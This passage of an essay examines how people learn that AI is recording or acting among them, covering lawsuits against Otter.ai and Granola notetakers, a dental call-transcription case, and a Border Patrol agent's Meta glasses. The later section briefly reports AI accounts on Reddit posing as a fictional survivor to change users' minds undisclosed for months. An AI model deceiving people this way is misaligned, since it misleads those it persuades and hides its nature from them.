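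Justin Brewer joined a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where Otter.ai's AI notetaker was running, although he had no Otter account, according to Gizmodo's *Otter.ai Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, a proposed class action, he alleges that Otter recorded and used his conversations without his prior consent. Otter can email participants in advance to say that the notetaker will join, but this feature is off by default, according to eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge*. According to the suit, even a participant who knew about the recording would have had to read Otter's privacy policy to learn that the company might use it to train AI.

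A notetaker that appears in the list of participants may show that somebody is taking notes, but not that another company keeps the conversation for its own use. Recording lights have the same limitation.

Other plaintiffs who have joined the litigation allege that Otter kept recording job interviews and medical consultations after participants had tried to disable the notetaker, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026). If true, this is worse than a missing notice, because a patient who believes the recording has stopped may talk more freely than one who never thought about it.

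Otter denies wrongdoing and argues that it can't be an outside eavesdropper because it only provides a service to the host or account holder. In August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee in California allowed the main wiretapping and voice-data claims to proceed. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some of the privacy claims but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true, and she has not found that Otter did what the plaintiffs allege.

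Perplexity and Otter both argued, in effect, that the company merely supplies a tool and the customer is the one using it. This argument worked for Perplexity on appeal but has not yet worked for Otter. The cases involve different laws and different alleged facts. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. It would be easier to argue that a notetaker is only the host's tool if it deleted everything after sending the host a summary, but the deletion would not make the other participants any better informed.

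In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a similar claim about calls to dental clinics. A patient, the bystander in this case, alleged that Heartland Dental's phone provider, RingCentral, had used AI to transcribe and summarise calls and analyse callers' sentiment without their knowledge or consent. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the patient relied only on federal wiretap law. That law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation agrees, while California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The dismissal therefore doesn't settle what callers can demand under stricter state laws.

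A notetaker can also record a meeting without appearing in it. Granola captures sound directly from its user's computer, so no extra participant shows up on the call. Participants are much less likely to notice it than a bot whose name appears on the screen. The plaintiffs in a proposed class action filed in July 2026 allege that the company deliberately designed Granola to work without telling everyone. If companies are sued only over notetakers that people notice, they will have a reason to make them less visible.

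If a software company leaves consent to its customers, meeting guests may not learn that AI is transcribing them. A host who likes having a transcript may forget to mention it, or may say nothing because they expect a guest to object. ZwillGen warns in *First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* that a privacy policy can become a liability if a company uses it to make its customers responsible for obtaining informed consent. A notice shown by the software to every participant would depend less on the host, although it wouldn't prove that the participants had agreed.

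### A Border Patrol agent's recording light

During immigration raids in Charlotte, North Carolina, in late 2025, people photographed and filmed a Border Patrol agent wearing Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with the recording light on, according to 404 Media's *Border Patrol Agent Recorded Raid with Meta’s Ray-Ban Smart Glasses*. Customs and Border Protection, which includes the Border Patrol, told 404 Media that it does not allow employees to use personal recording devices and has no arrangement with Meta. This indicates that the glasses were the agent's own.

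404 Media had earlier seen photographs of CBP officials in the same brand of glasses, but no light was on in any of them, so it couldn't tell whether the officials were recording. The cameras may have been off. But Meta's light blinks during video, so a photograph can catch it between blinks. If the light is on half the time, three photographs of a working light, taken at unrelated moments during recording, have a one in eight chance of all showing it dark. An officer could also have bought glasses from someone who disables the light. A lit light in a photograph is therefore much stronger evidence that the glasses are recording than a dark light is that they aren't.

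A photograph of the lit light alone doesn't fully prove that the agent was recording. On Meta's 2023 model, the light also comes on for AI requests, so if the agent was wearing that model, the photograph would show only that the camera was in use. CBP's statement establishes the agency's policy, but it is not a finding that this agent broke the rule or an admission by the agent.

The light didn't stop the agent from filming, and the people caught up in the raid may not have noticed it. It was useful because someone else photographed it and a journalist could compare the pictures with a rule. If a private citizen had worn the same glasses on the same street, observers could have documented the light just as well, but they might have had no rule to compare it with.

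### How people found out

In Charlotte, the signal alerted observers while the glasses were in use, but Reddit's users found out only when the researchers told them, about five months after the first AI comments. Anyone who had changed their mind because of a fictional survivor had been misled until then. The researchers told users because their study included a disclosure step. A company that secretly promotes its products on the same forum has no such step, and its accounts could keep posting indefinitely.

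Amazon found Comet through its own investigation. It has engineers, records of every request to its store, and a financial reason to look, while the dental receptionist has none of these. Meeting participants are between these two, because they may see a notetaker on the screen or receive its summary afterwards, and can then read the company's policy. With a tool like Granola, they may need the host to tell them it is active.

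All four cases became public because somebody found out, so they overrepresent AI use that is easy to discover. Suppose 1,000 organisations use AI covertly, and 900 hide it well and have a 1% chance of exposure, while 100 are careless and have a 40% chance. About nine of the careful organisations and 40 of the careless ones would be exposed. Someone who read all 49 reports would conclude that about 80% of covert users are careless, when the true share is 10%.

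Signals that work without trouble are also missing from the record. If a host announces a notetaker and everyone agrees to it, nobody sues and no journalist writes about it. The light in Charlotte made the news only because the agent wasn't supposed to be recording.
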